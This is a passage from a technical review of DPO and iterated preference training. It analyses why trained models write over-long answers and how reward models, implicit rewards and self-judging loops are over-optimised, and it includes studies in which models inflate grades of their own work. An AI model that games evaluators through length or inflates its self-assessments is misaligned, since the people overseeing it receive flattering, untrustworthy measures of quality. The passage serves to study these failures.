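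A new subject therefore doesn't always put the implicit reward at a disadvantage. The original DPO paper gave an early sign of this. Rafailov and colleagues tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles, and GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the human-written one 36 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for PPO. However, that experiment measured the quality of the policies, not the accuracy of their rewards, and Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward less accurate after a similar move from Reddit to news.

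Lin and colleagues also kept the prompts from the training distribution and changed only the answers, using those of a different model, including a version that had already been through iterated DPO. The implicit reward was again less accurate. They then used each reward to label two further rounds of training for a 2-billion-parameter model. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

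## Does one round of DPO produce over-long answers for this reason?

Park and colleagues were the first to study length exploitation in DPO, and they attributed it to how the implicit reward behaves on unfamiliar answers. Their length measurements are clear, but their explanation is less certain because their main test could have given a similar result if something else had made the answers longer.

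### The original experiment

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They then ran DPO with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts from each trained model.

| Length in tokens | Chosen answers, mean | Rejected answers, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | about 74 |
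| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | about 14 |

Chosen and rejected answers differ in length by about a twentieth of a standard deviation in the dialogue data and a fifth in the summaries, so length only weakly predicts which answer was chosen. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as expected, since they weaken the penalty for departing from the reference model.

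In one dialogue, a user with couches and beds to move asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. Before DPO, the model answered "No." Afterwards, it wrote a rambling paragraph that suggested buying the driver's manual on Amazon and ended with the benefits of less plastic packaging. Park and colleagues chose this example to show DPO at a disadvantage, but it illustrates what the extra tokens can contain.

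One round of DPO doesn't always double the length of answers. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Phi-2, a model of similar size, wrote 252 tokens on average before DPO and 276 afterwards, an increase of just under 10 per cent. The DPO training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts with answers written by language models and ranked by GPT.

### The regression of reward on length

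Park and colleagues then tested whether the implicit reward depends on length. They computed it for the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset, and for answers sampled from the trained policy. For each group they fitted a straight line of reward against length and measured how much of the variance in reward it explained. They found little or no relationship in the dataset's answers, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in the policy's own answers.

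They argue that a DPO policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so if the policy exploits length, that reward must be higher for longer answers. Since this is true only for answers from outside the dataset, they conclude that out-of-distribution exploitation causes the answers to get longer.

The link between policy and reward holds by definition, which limits what it can explain. If a policy writes longer answers for any reason, those answers have gained probability and so have a higher implicit reward.

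The correlation may also be partly mechanical. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum with one term per token. When the policy itself writes the answer, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big) \ge 0$$

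Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before the current one. When the policy writes the answer, each extra token therefore adds to the sum on average. If each token adds 0.05, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 5 and one of 300 tokens has 15, even if training changed only the policy's tone. When the reference model writes the answer, each token subtracts from the sum on average. The dataset's answers come from neither model, but the reference model usually resembles them more because of its fine-tuning. We would therefore expect almost any policy that has moved away from its reference model to show a stronger link between reward and length on its own answers than on the dataset's.

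Two other results fit this reading. *LaSeR* (2025) plots the implicit reward along 32 solutions to one maths problem, sampled from a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning rather than DPO. In every solution, the reward rose with the number of tokens. The range of 30 to 46 per cent also includes policies that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty in the loss. Those policies wrote answers much closer to the original length, so a strong correlation doesn't require answers to grow much longer.

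The implicit reward may still favour length itself, and the regression can't separate that from the mechanical effect. The distinction matters less to anyone using the implicit reward to label new answers, since longer answers will tend to win either way.

### Early convergence and the judge

DPO often reaches its best win rate early in training. Park and colleagues studied this on the dialogue data by testing the model at intervals over two epochs (passes through the data). Within the first tenth of an epoch, its answers had almost doubled in length. That is about 130 updates, before the learning rate finishes its 150-update warm-up to full value. The win rate peaked at the same point, but length and KL divergence kept rising afterwards.

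In a second run, with a length penalty in the loss, answers hardly lengthened at first and the win rate rose throughout training. By the end, it had exceeded the ordinary run's win rate with answers about half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which raises its win rate under a judge that favours length, and then fails to learn subtler features of the preferences.

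The judge, GPT-4, can't have caused the lengthening, because people labelled both main datasets and length was measured by counting tokens. But it can explain why longer answers scored better. If GPT-4 rewarded the extra length, the early peak overstates how much the answers had improved, and true quality may have peaked at another time or hardly risen at all. With UltraFeedback, a language model ranked the answers, so the judge's preferences do affect training, but as a bias in the labels.

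### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

The learned reward can differ from true quality in ways other than length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation more generally. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, with seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards; and SLiC, which stops widening that gap once it is large enough.

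For all three losses, the win rate against the dataset's summaries first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO held up better, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. The win rates roughly followed a curve from earlier work on reinforcement learning with reward models:

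$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b differ between settings, and the curve peaks when log d equals a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall but not this particular formula.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also repeated the regression of the log-ratio on length. Length explained more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when a large β kept the policy close to its reference model. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when its capacity is limited or it can't move far from its reference. The result for β is consistent with the longer answers at small β, because length can account for most of a policy's change even when that change is small. The mechanical effect could inflate all these correlations,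 but it doesn't obviously explain why the smallest model has the strongest correlation.

Penalising length did not eliminate over-optimisation, which may even have become worse. The win rate of models with the length penalty still rose and then fell, so length exploitation explains at most part of the decline.

### A token-level version of bootstrapping

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also give the phrase "OOD bootstrapping" a definition, which Park and colleagues had left out. (Three people worked on both papers.) They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state s. If r(s, y) is the reward for adding token y, the value of a state satisfies

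$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,y)+V(s,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where V(s, y) is the value of the text after adding y. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, including those that never followed this text in the training data. An error in the value of an unseen token therefore affects the value of the state before it.

The size of the effect depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives one unseen token a probability of 1 per cent, and the trained network values that token at 1 when it should be 0, but correctly values every other token at 0. The state's value should then be 0, but it comes out at 0.03 when β is 0.5, 0.54 when β is 0.1 and 0.77 when β is 0.05. With a small β, the formula behaves much like the maximum in Q-learning.

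This is closer to Q-learning than treating a whole answer as one action. But the equation only describes how the values implied by a trained policy relate to each other. DPO never uses the equation's right-hand side as a training target, so a single round still involves extrapolation without feedback. The longer answers at small β also follow from the standard closed-form solution for the optimal policy, so they don't favour this account over plain extrapolation.

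### Length bias in the labels

The simplest rival explanation is that people prefer longer answers and DPO learns this from them. Even a length gap of only 5 or 8 per cent could lead DPO to double the length of answers, because DPO isn't supposed to reproduce the gap. With a small β, a mild preference in the reward becomes a strong one in the output.

DPO can greatly amplify a preference even when the answers don't differ in length. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ended each answer in a set of preference pairs with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They used simulated annotators with a built-in preference for certain names, of about 1.0 on average in log-odds. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the favoured name therefore had a 73 per cent chance of winning. The policy began with equal probabilities for the names, but after DPO it gave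 the favoured kind a probability of 0.96. Because every answer in the data carried such a signature, this increase did not depend on unfamiliar answers or extra tokens.

Amplification of this kind could account for much of the doubling in length. But the model can only choose between the available kinds of name, whereas its answers can keep getting longer. Once a policy writes answers longer than those in the data, its reward for them is extrapolated, whatever made them longer. The two explanations are therefore compatible. The labels and a small β can push the policy towards longer answers, and the reward, which the data doesn't constrain at those lengths, can fail to stop it.

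Ferrara and colleagues also used 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators. They added a term to the loss for annotators' bias towards longer answers, so that the policy would not learn it. This removed about half of DPO's lengthening in models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The other half may not come from extrapolation, because their method counted an answer as long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair, so it missed any bias towards answers that were longer by less than that.

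The labels also can't show how much of the preference for length is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes look the same whether length makes answers better or every annotator overrates length by the same amount. A researcher who calls length spurious is therefore relying on other evidence of quality.

### A loss that sums over tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss itself depends on length. The gap between the two implicit rewards is

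$$\Delta = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x)} - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x)}$$

where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the log-ratio is 0.01 for every token, the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The sums are 3 and 1, so with β at 0.1 the chosen answer leads by 0.2, although its tokens are no better than those of the other answer. Lu and colleagues call this an overestimated reward. If the shorter answer had won, its reward would have been underestimated. They argue that DPO therefore learns too much from long winners and too little from short ones.

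This explanation has two gaps. First, it assumes that both answers are gaining probability, but in DPO both often lose it. At a log-ratio of −0.01 per token, a 300-token winner sums to −3 and a 100-token loser to −1, so DPO underrates the long winner. Second, a higher Δ reduces a pair's weight in the DPO update, so overestimating the winner's reward should make the pair count for less. A long answer does contribute more terms to the update, but it does so whether it won or lost, so at the start of training these contributions should roughly cancel unless winners are longer on average. Summing over tokens therefore more plausibly amplifies a length bias in the labels than acts as a separate cause.

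*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization (2024)* also finds that DPO is sensitive to length, but its argument starts from raw probabilities. An answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, each at most one, so longer answers tend to have smaller probabilities. However, the DPO loss uses the log of the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, and most of that difference cancels in the ratio.

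Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, also serves as a test. For each pair, it randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, and sums over only those. If answers grow longer because DPO sums over unequal lengths, SamPO should stop the growth.

They split UltraFeedback into two subsets of 27,000 pairs each, one where the chosen answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They then trained Tulu2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset. After ordinary DPO, its average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 when the chosen answers were longer and 40.6 when they were shorter. SamPO raised the second score to 49.7 and left the first almost unchanged, so the choice of loss clearly matters here. But length predicted the chosen answer perfectly in both subsets, so the low score could also come from the model learning to favour short answers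 too strongly.

The lengths of the answers give a more direct test:

| Average length in tokens | Before DPO | After DPO | After SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, general instructions | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, general instructions | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | not given | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | not given | 54 | 70 |

For Tulu2-13B, SamPO removed only 30 per cent of the growth in length. Averaging the log-ratios over each answer and rescaling them removed about 80 per cent, with a final length of 283 tokens, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 17.6 to 14.5 per cent. In dialogue, SamPO cut the length by more than half. DPO's answer length there was close to the 256-token limit, so most of those answers probably ran until the software cut them off. On summaries, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's.

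*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) found that SamPO shrank an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to "Answer:" and a letter in a question-answering experiment. Equalising the number of tokens evidently changes answer length, but not in a consistent direction, so the sum over tokens can't be the whole explanation.

The Llama3 result is hard to explain by the loss or the labels alone. Llama3, Phi-2 and Tulu2 were trained on the same dataset with the same loss and β, but Llama3's answers grew no longer, while Phi-2's grew by 9 per cent and Tulu2's by 42 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama3 was stable because its developers had already given it extensive preference training. Its learning rate was also less than half of Tulu2's, which may have limited how much it changed. In any case, the starting model and the training settings have a large influence on the outcome.

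### Larger and newer models

Direct replications of Park and colleagues' regression on larger models are hard to find. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia is the largest model discussed here for which anyone compared length with the implicit reward after DPO. Studies of models with 8 billion parameters or more mostly report how long the answers became, which shows that lengthening can happen at that size but not what causes it.

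Answers may also be too long because the model fails to stop, which average length can't distinguish from elaboration. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model with a variant of DPO that reverses the labels of some pairs. The model repeated itself until it reached the length limit in 2.8 per cent of answers at the best point in training, and in 14 per cent by the end, when it had been trained too long. They had already excluded the token that ends an answer from the loss, because lowering the probability of complete answers also made the model less likely to end them and caused endless repetition. Ordinary DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, so it could make a model less likely to stop in a similar way, though they did not test whether this explains Park and colleagues' results.

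Newer datasets make the original puzzle harder to study, because many have a much larger length bias. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which a larger Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The chosen answer was longer in about 82 per cent of pairs, with a median difference of more than 500 characters. When a model trained on such data writes longer answers, it is following a strong pattern in the labels, so there is less need to explain the growth by extrapolation. For an Olmo 2 preference mixture, the same paper reports that the chosen answer was longer in 55 per cent of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters, which is closer to the small gaps in Park and colleagues' data.

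Developers already control for length during DPO, although the cause of the over-long answers is not settled. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, says that the unfiltered preference data had a length bias and that answers became substantially shorter when the developers controlled for it during DPO. Benchmark scores fell at first, but the model ended up stronger after reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) cites the token-sum explanation as the reason for dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length, and states that this removes the bias.

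## What happens when the model's answers are fed back over several rounds?

In a single round of offline DPO, the policy's over-long answers never enter the training data. In iterated preference optimisation they do, so a preference for longer answers can take effect again in every round. How fast answers grow then depends mainly on the source of the labels and the choice of reference model. Simple arithmetic gives the expected growth if training works perfectly, but real training departs from it considerably.

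### A fixed reward and a moving reference

Suppose the labeller's reward never changes and each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model. Every round then has the closed-form solution that DPO starts from, with the latest policy in place of the original reference. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) writes the update as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

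The earlier result that T rounds equal one round at β/T follows from this recursion. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reach the same recursion for training on answers that a program can check.

To apply this to length, suppose the original model's answers to a prompt have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, with a normal distribution. Let the reward rise by 0.001 per token. This is a very weak bias: an answer 50 tokens longer than an equally good one wins 51 per cent of the time. Multiplying a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation s by exp(cℓ/β), where ℓ is length and c the reward per token, gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and the mean

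$$\mu + \frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the mean rises by 0.001 × 2,500 / 0.1, or 25 tokens. The next round starts from a mean of 225 tokens and adds another 25, as does each round after it.

The KL divergence between one round's policy and the next is always 0.125, so a developer who monitored only that would see nothing unusual. But the divergence from the original model grows with the square of the total shift. After eight rounds, when the mean length has doubled to 400 tokens, it is 8.

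Keeping the original reference model stops the growth. Every round then has the same best policy, and the mean stays at 225. Developers may still want to replace the reference when they trust the reward. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that replacing it each round gave a much better final model in maths experiments, although the variety of solutions fell quickly.

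According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), replacing the reference passes errors on, because a policy that has learned from noisy labels then shapes the next round's objective. In the arithmetic above, though, passing on a bias isn't enough to make it grow. The labels must also favour longer answers in each new round. If length stopped affecting them after round one, the mean would stay at 225 however often the reference changed.

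### Labels from the policy's own implicit reward

The implicit reward compares the policy's probability for an answer with an earlier model's, and the choice of earlier model changes the result. If it is the original model π₀, the reward in round t is β log(π_t/π₀). Putting this into the update cancels β:

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\cdot\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}$$

Any tilt the policy has relative to π₀ doubles each round. If the first round adds 25 tokens, the total shift is 50 tokens after the second round and 100 after the third. A larger β would make the first step smaller but would not slow the doubling.

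If the comparison is with the previous round's policy, the update is instead

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\cdot\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}$$

Each new round repeats the previous round's change, so growth is linear. After the first round, the labels add no information because they only reproduce the reward that the policy learned in that round.

| Total shift in mean length (tokens) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
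|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, original reference kept | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Fixed reward, reference replaced | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Implicit reward against the previous model, reference replaced | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Implicit reward against the original model, reference replaced | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Training a model on its own labels could make its answers shorter rather than longer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. Each round raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. At β = 1, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 4 times as probable after one round and 16 times after two. Long answers usually have lower probabilities than short ones, so this loop would tend to favour short answers.

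### What the arithmetic leaves out

The figures in the table assume that every round reaches its exact optimum and that labels are random draws with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Most real loops instead score several answers and pair the best with the worst. When two answers are equally good, a labeller that always picks the higher score chooses the longer one every time, whereas random labelling would choose it 51 per cent of the time.

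Length matters more when the answers differ less in quality. Suppose differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of 1, while length, which adds 0.001 to the score per token, contributes a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the labeller compares two random answers, the winners are about 3 tokens longer than the losers on average. If it picks the best and worst of 16, the average gap is about 9 tokens. That gap rises to about 35 tokens if the 16 answers vary only a quarter as much in quality but just as much in length.

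When a labeller never contradicts itself, the DPO loss has no exact optimum, because it keeps falling as the policy separates preferred answers from rejected ones more widely. The learning rate and the number of updates determine how far each round moves the policy, and developers often use win rate to decide when to stop.

The equivalence between T rounds and one round at β/T also fails when the number of samples is limited. In the example, only about one in 32,000 of the original model's answers is longer than 400 tokens, the average length after eight rounds. Shu and colleagues show that a model trained once on stored answers cannot recover the correct probability for answers missing from the sample. More passes over the same data do not help, but sampling again from the improved policy does. DPO can generalise to lengths it has not seen, but repeated sampling gives the labeller longer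 answers to choose from, whether or not the extra text is useful.

### Rounds with a fixed reward model

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, give the clearest example of runaway length. They started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and labelled all the data with a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used answers from other models. In rounds two and three, they sampled two answers per prompt from the latest policy, marked the higher-reward answer as chosen, and replaced the reference model.

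| | Length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round | about 2,060 | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The lengths and the two win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where the baseline answers, from a version of GPT-4, average about 2,000 characters. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are separate benchmarks that also use GPT-4 models as judges. (The paper's text gives the unmodified run's length-controlled win rate as 12 per cent, but its results table has 45.5. The 12 is evidently the gap between the two win rates.)

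Without a penalty, the second and third rounds made answers almost three times as long. AlpacaEval scores rose even after the correction for length, but scores on the other two benchmarks fell below where they had been after the first round. One of the long answers explains why the moon is visible by day, sums up, offers "a step-by-step breakdown" of the same points and then sums up again. It also includes the false claim that a full moon looks brighter than the sun. Another, on teaching French to a cat, reached the token limit.

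With a fixed reward, the idealised model predicts that answers lengthen by the same amount each round. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the first round added about 700 characters and the next two added about 1,800 each on average. This apparent acceleration is a poor test of the formula, because the first round used other models' answers and the researchers chose β separately for each round.

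The penalised run makes a better control, since it used the same values of β. From round two onwards, it added α times the length difference, in tokens, to the gap between the implicit rewards inside the loss:

$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\mathrm{pm} + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here pm is the usual difference between the two log-ratios, and α was 0.02. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1, so the loss treats the pair as already partly learned. At the start of a round, that pair gets a weight of 0.27 in the update, compared with 0.73 for a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter. With the extra term, answer length stayed between 1,938 and 2,058 characters in all three rounds. The reward model's average score for the policy's answers still rose, from −5.28 in the second round's data to −4.31 in the third's. Something other than length therefore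 raised the reward, possibly better content or features such as formatting.

### Why self-generated pairs may favour length

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, separated the effect of the answers from that of the labeller by changing one factor at a time. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for a single round on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM in the table is a separate, fixed ranking model.

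| Answers in the pairs | Labeller | Length after training (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' | GPT-4 | 1,664 | 20.4% |
| Other models' | PairRM | 1,623 | 20.8% |
| The policy's own | PairRM | 2,198 | 23.7% |
| The policy's own, to generated prompts | PairRM | 2,130 | 26.0% |

Changing the labeller made almost no difference, but switching to the policy's own answers made the trained model's answers 35 per cent longer after just one round. On-policy answers should reduce extrapolation, but evidently they don't necessarily reduce length exploitation.

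Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the similarity of self-generated answers. The chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86 when the policy wrote both and 0.64 when other models wrote them, where 1 means the texts are identical. Similar answers are harder for a reward model to rank by quality, so a small preference for length can decide more of the labels. The example above shows the same effect, with the gap rising from 9 to 35 tokens as quality varied less.

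Shen and colleagues also hypothesise that DPO overestimates the gradient for such pairs, but they did not measure the gradients. This claim is less convincing because the policy equals its reference at the start of a round, so every pair has a weight of exactly one half, however similar its answers. Where two answers share text, their contributions to the update also tend to cancel.

Their modified loss multiplies the reference model's part of the DPO loss by 1 + α:

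$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - (1+\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Shen and colleagues describe the extra term as a measure of whether the reference model agrees with the labeller. With this term, the best policy becomes proportional to π_ref^(1+α) exp(r/β), so the term favours answers that already have high probability under the reference model. Each token in the self-generated answers lowers an answer's log-probability by about 0.27 on average. With α at 0.05, the term therefore lowers the log-weight by roughly 0.013 per extra token, slightly more than the 0.01 added by the invented reward of 0.001 per token. The new loss thus works partly as a length penalty, though they found only a moderate correlation (−0.47) between the added term and the length difference.

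The full method, AIPO, also trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers, because the modified loss alone lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. On Mistral-7B, AIPO's answers averaged 2,423 characters, and its length-controlled win rate was 29.6 per cent. Another team had earlier used iterated DPO to train a model from the same starting model, prompts and ranker. That model's answers averaged 2,736 characters, and its length-controlled win rate was 26.4 per cent. Because different teams trained the two models, this comparison is less controlled than the one for the length penalty.

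Shen and colleagues also ran ordinary iterated DPO on several starting models and found that stronger ones generally had less trouble with length. But they compared their multi-round runs with single-round runs that had fewer training steps, so some of the extra length could come from the additional training rather than from feedback.

### Rounds labelled by the implicit reward

Chen and colleagues start their loop with models that have already had one round of DPO, and label new answers with the implicit reward. When they sampled 16 answers per prompt and took the best and worst, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, which supplied the pairs for the original DPO round, the length difference was distributed almost evenly around zero. The second round's data therefore had a strong bias towards longer answers that the first round's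 data lacked.

This gap may arise because the first round taught the policy to favour longer answers, or because length is mechanically linked to the implicit reward on the policy's own answers. Either way, the next round trains on pairs in which the longer answer is usually the preferred one.

Chen and colleagues subtract a per-character penalty from the implicit reward before choosing the pairs. They search for the penalty that brings the average length difference closest to zero. At 0.023 per character, the difference fell from 1,031 to −21. The table shows the results after one round for Zephyr-7B, with and without pairs from the original dataset mixed in.

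| Penalty per character | Own pairs only: length | Own pairs only: length-controlled win rate | Half original pairs: length | Half original pairs: length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3% | 2,600 | 15.9% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% | 1,848 | 19.0% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% | 1,185 | 14.9% |

Without the length penalty, self-labelling barely improved on the starting model's 12.7 per cent. Doubling the penalty made answers much shorter and lost most of the gain. Mixing in original pairs meant that half the training data had no length bias, but this did not reduce answer length unless the penalty was also present, so a labeller's bias can evidently persist even when a large share of the data is good.

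Despite the bias, the labels were fairly accurate. On 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on out-of-distribution answers, perhaps because the rewards had to rank answers from a different source. But GPT-4o may also be biased towards longer answers, which would account for part of the agreement.

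The penalty did not stop performance from eventually falling as the loop was repeated. With both safeguards in place, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0 to 20.7 per cent in the second round, then fell to 14.0 in the third. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 25.1 to 27.6 per cent, then fell to 20.6. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the decline. A similar decline can occur without feedback. When they continued ordinary DPO on the original pairs, with no new answers, Zephyr fell from 13.4 to 5.0 per cent between the first and second extra rounds, while Llama 3 held steady.

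Their scores compare the policy with the previous round's model, a setup that produces linear growth in the idealised model. They give no lengths for the later rounds, so we cannot tell from their results whether growth would have been linear without the penalty.

### Rounds judged by the model itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of grading, then ran two rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and graded each three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed the preference pair. They did not correct for answer length.

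In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) later repeated the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a step in which the model also compares its own judgements and trains on the better ones. The table gives the average length of answers on AlpacaEval, in characters.

| | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
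| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's answers grew 42 per cent longer in the first round and 64 per cent longer in the second. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent, but Yuan and colleagues did not correct this for length and note that length may have contributed. They also preferred the later models in their own blind comparison on 50 prompts. The accelerating growth in length resembles the doubling case, but the second round had 75 per cent more training pairs than the first, which could explain much of the acceleration.

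The model's accuracy as a judge, measured on human-ranked answers, rose from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent over the same period. But those answers came from a public dataset and did not include the increasingly long ones that the policy was writing, so the judge could improve on this measure and still overrate the policy's answers.

To control length, Wu and colleagues treat answers with similar grades as equally good. They use the shortest answer in the top tier as the chosen answer and the longest in the bottom tier as the rejected one. If the grades for a prompt run from 2 to 5 and the tier setting is 0.4, the top tier contains answers graded 3.8 or higher and the bottom tier contains those graded 3.2 or lower.

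Wu and colleagues call this control essential, but their own results show only a modest effect. When they turned it off for the fourth round, the meta-rewarding model reached 2,212 characters instead of 2,003, and the self-rewarding model 2,063 instead of 2,005. Their training details also show that the self-rewarding model had no such control in its second and third rounds. Its answers hardly changed in length during either. (In the first round, a simpler filter removed pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters.)

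The starting model probably explains much of the difference from Llama 2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote answers of nearly 2,000 characters before the loop began, and offline DPO did not lengthen its answers in the SamPO experiments either. Wu and colleagues also stopped training early in most rounds. Chen and colleagues offer further evidence that judges differ. When they prompted their own model to grade answers, none of the length penalties brought the average length difference closer to zero than leaving the grades unchanged.

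Another bias did grow in the meta-rewarding loop. When the model compared two of its own judgements, it chose the one with the higher grade 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. Training on these choices raised the average grade from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which made it harder to distinguish good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they blame its biases for limiting further progress. This is close to bootstrapping in Q-learning, since the model's inflated estimates helped set the targets for its next estimates.

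A model can increasingly overrate its own work even when its weights don't change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly criticise and revise their own outputs, accepting a revision only when the model graded it higher than the previous version. For translations from Yoruba, a human rater also scored 50 examples per model, both before the first revision and after the tenth. Between those two points, the gap between GPT-4's grades and the human scores grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The human scores showed no measurable improvement. Accepting only higher grades selects for grading errors in the model's favour, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning selects for overestimates.

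### A newer test with personality traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on traits other than length, with more control than in the 2024 per-round length measurements above. They used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a slight tendency, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, from about 100 examples. In each later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial one. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

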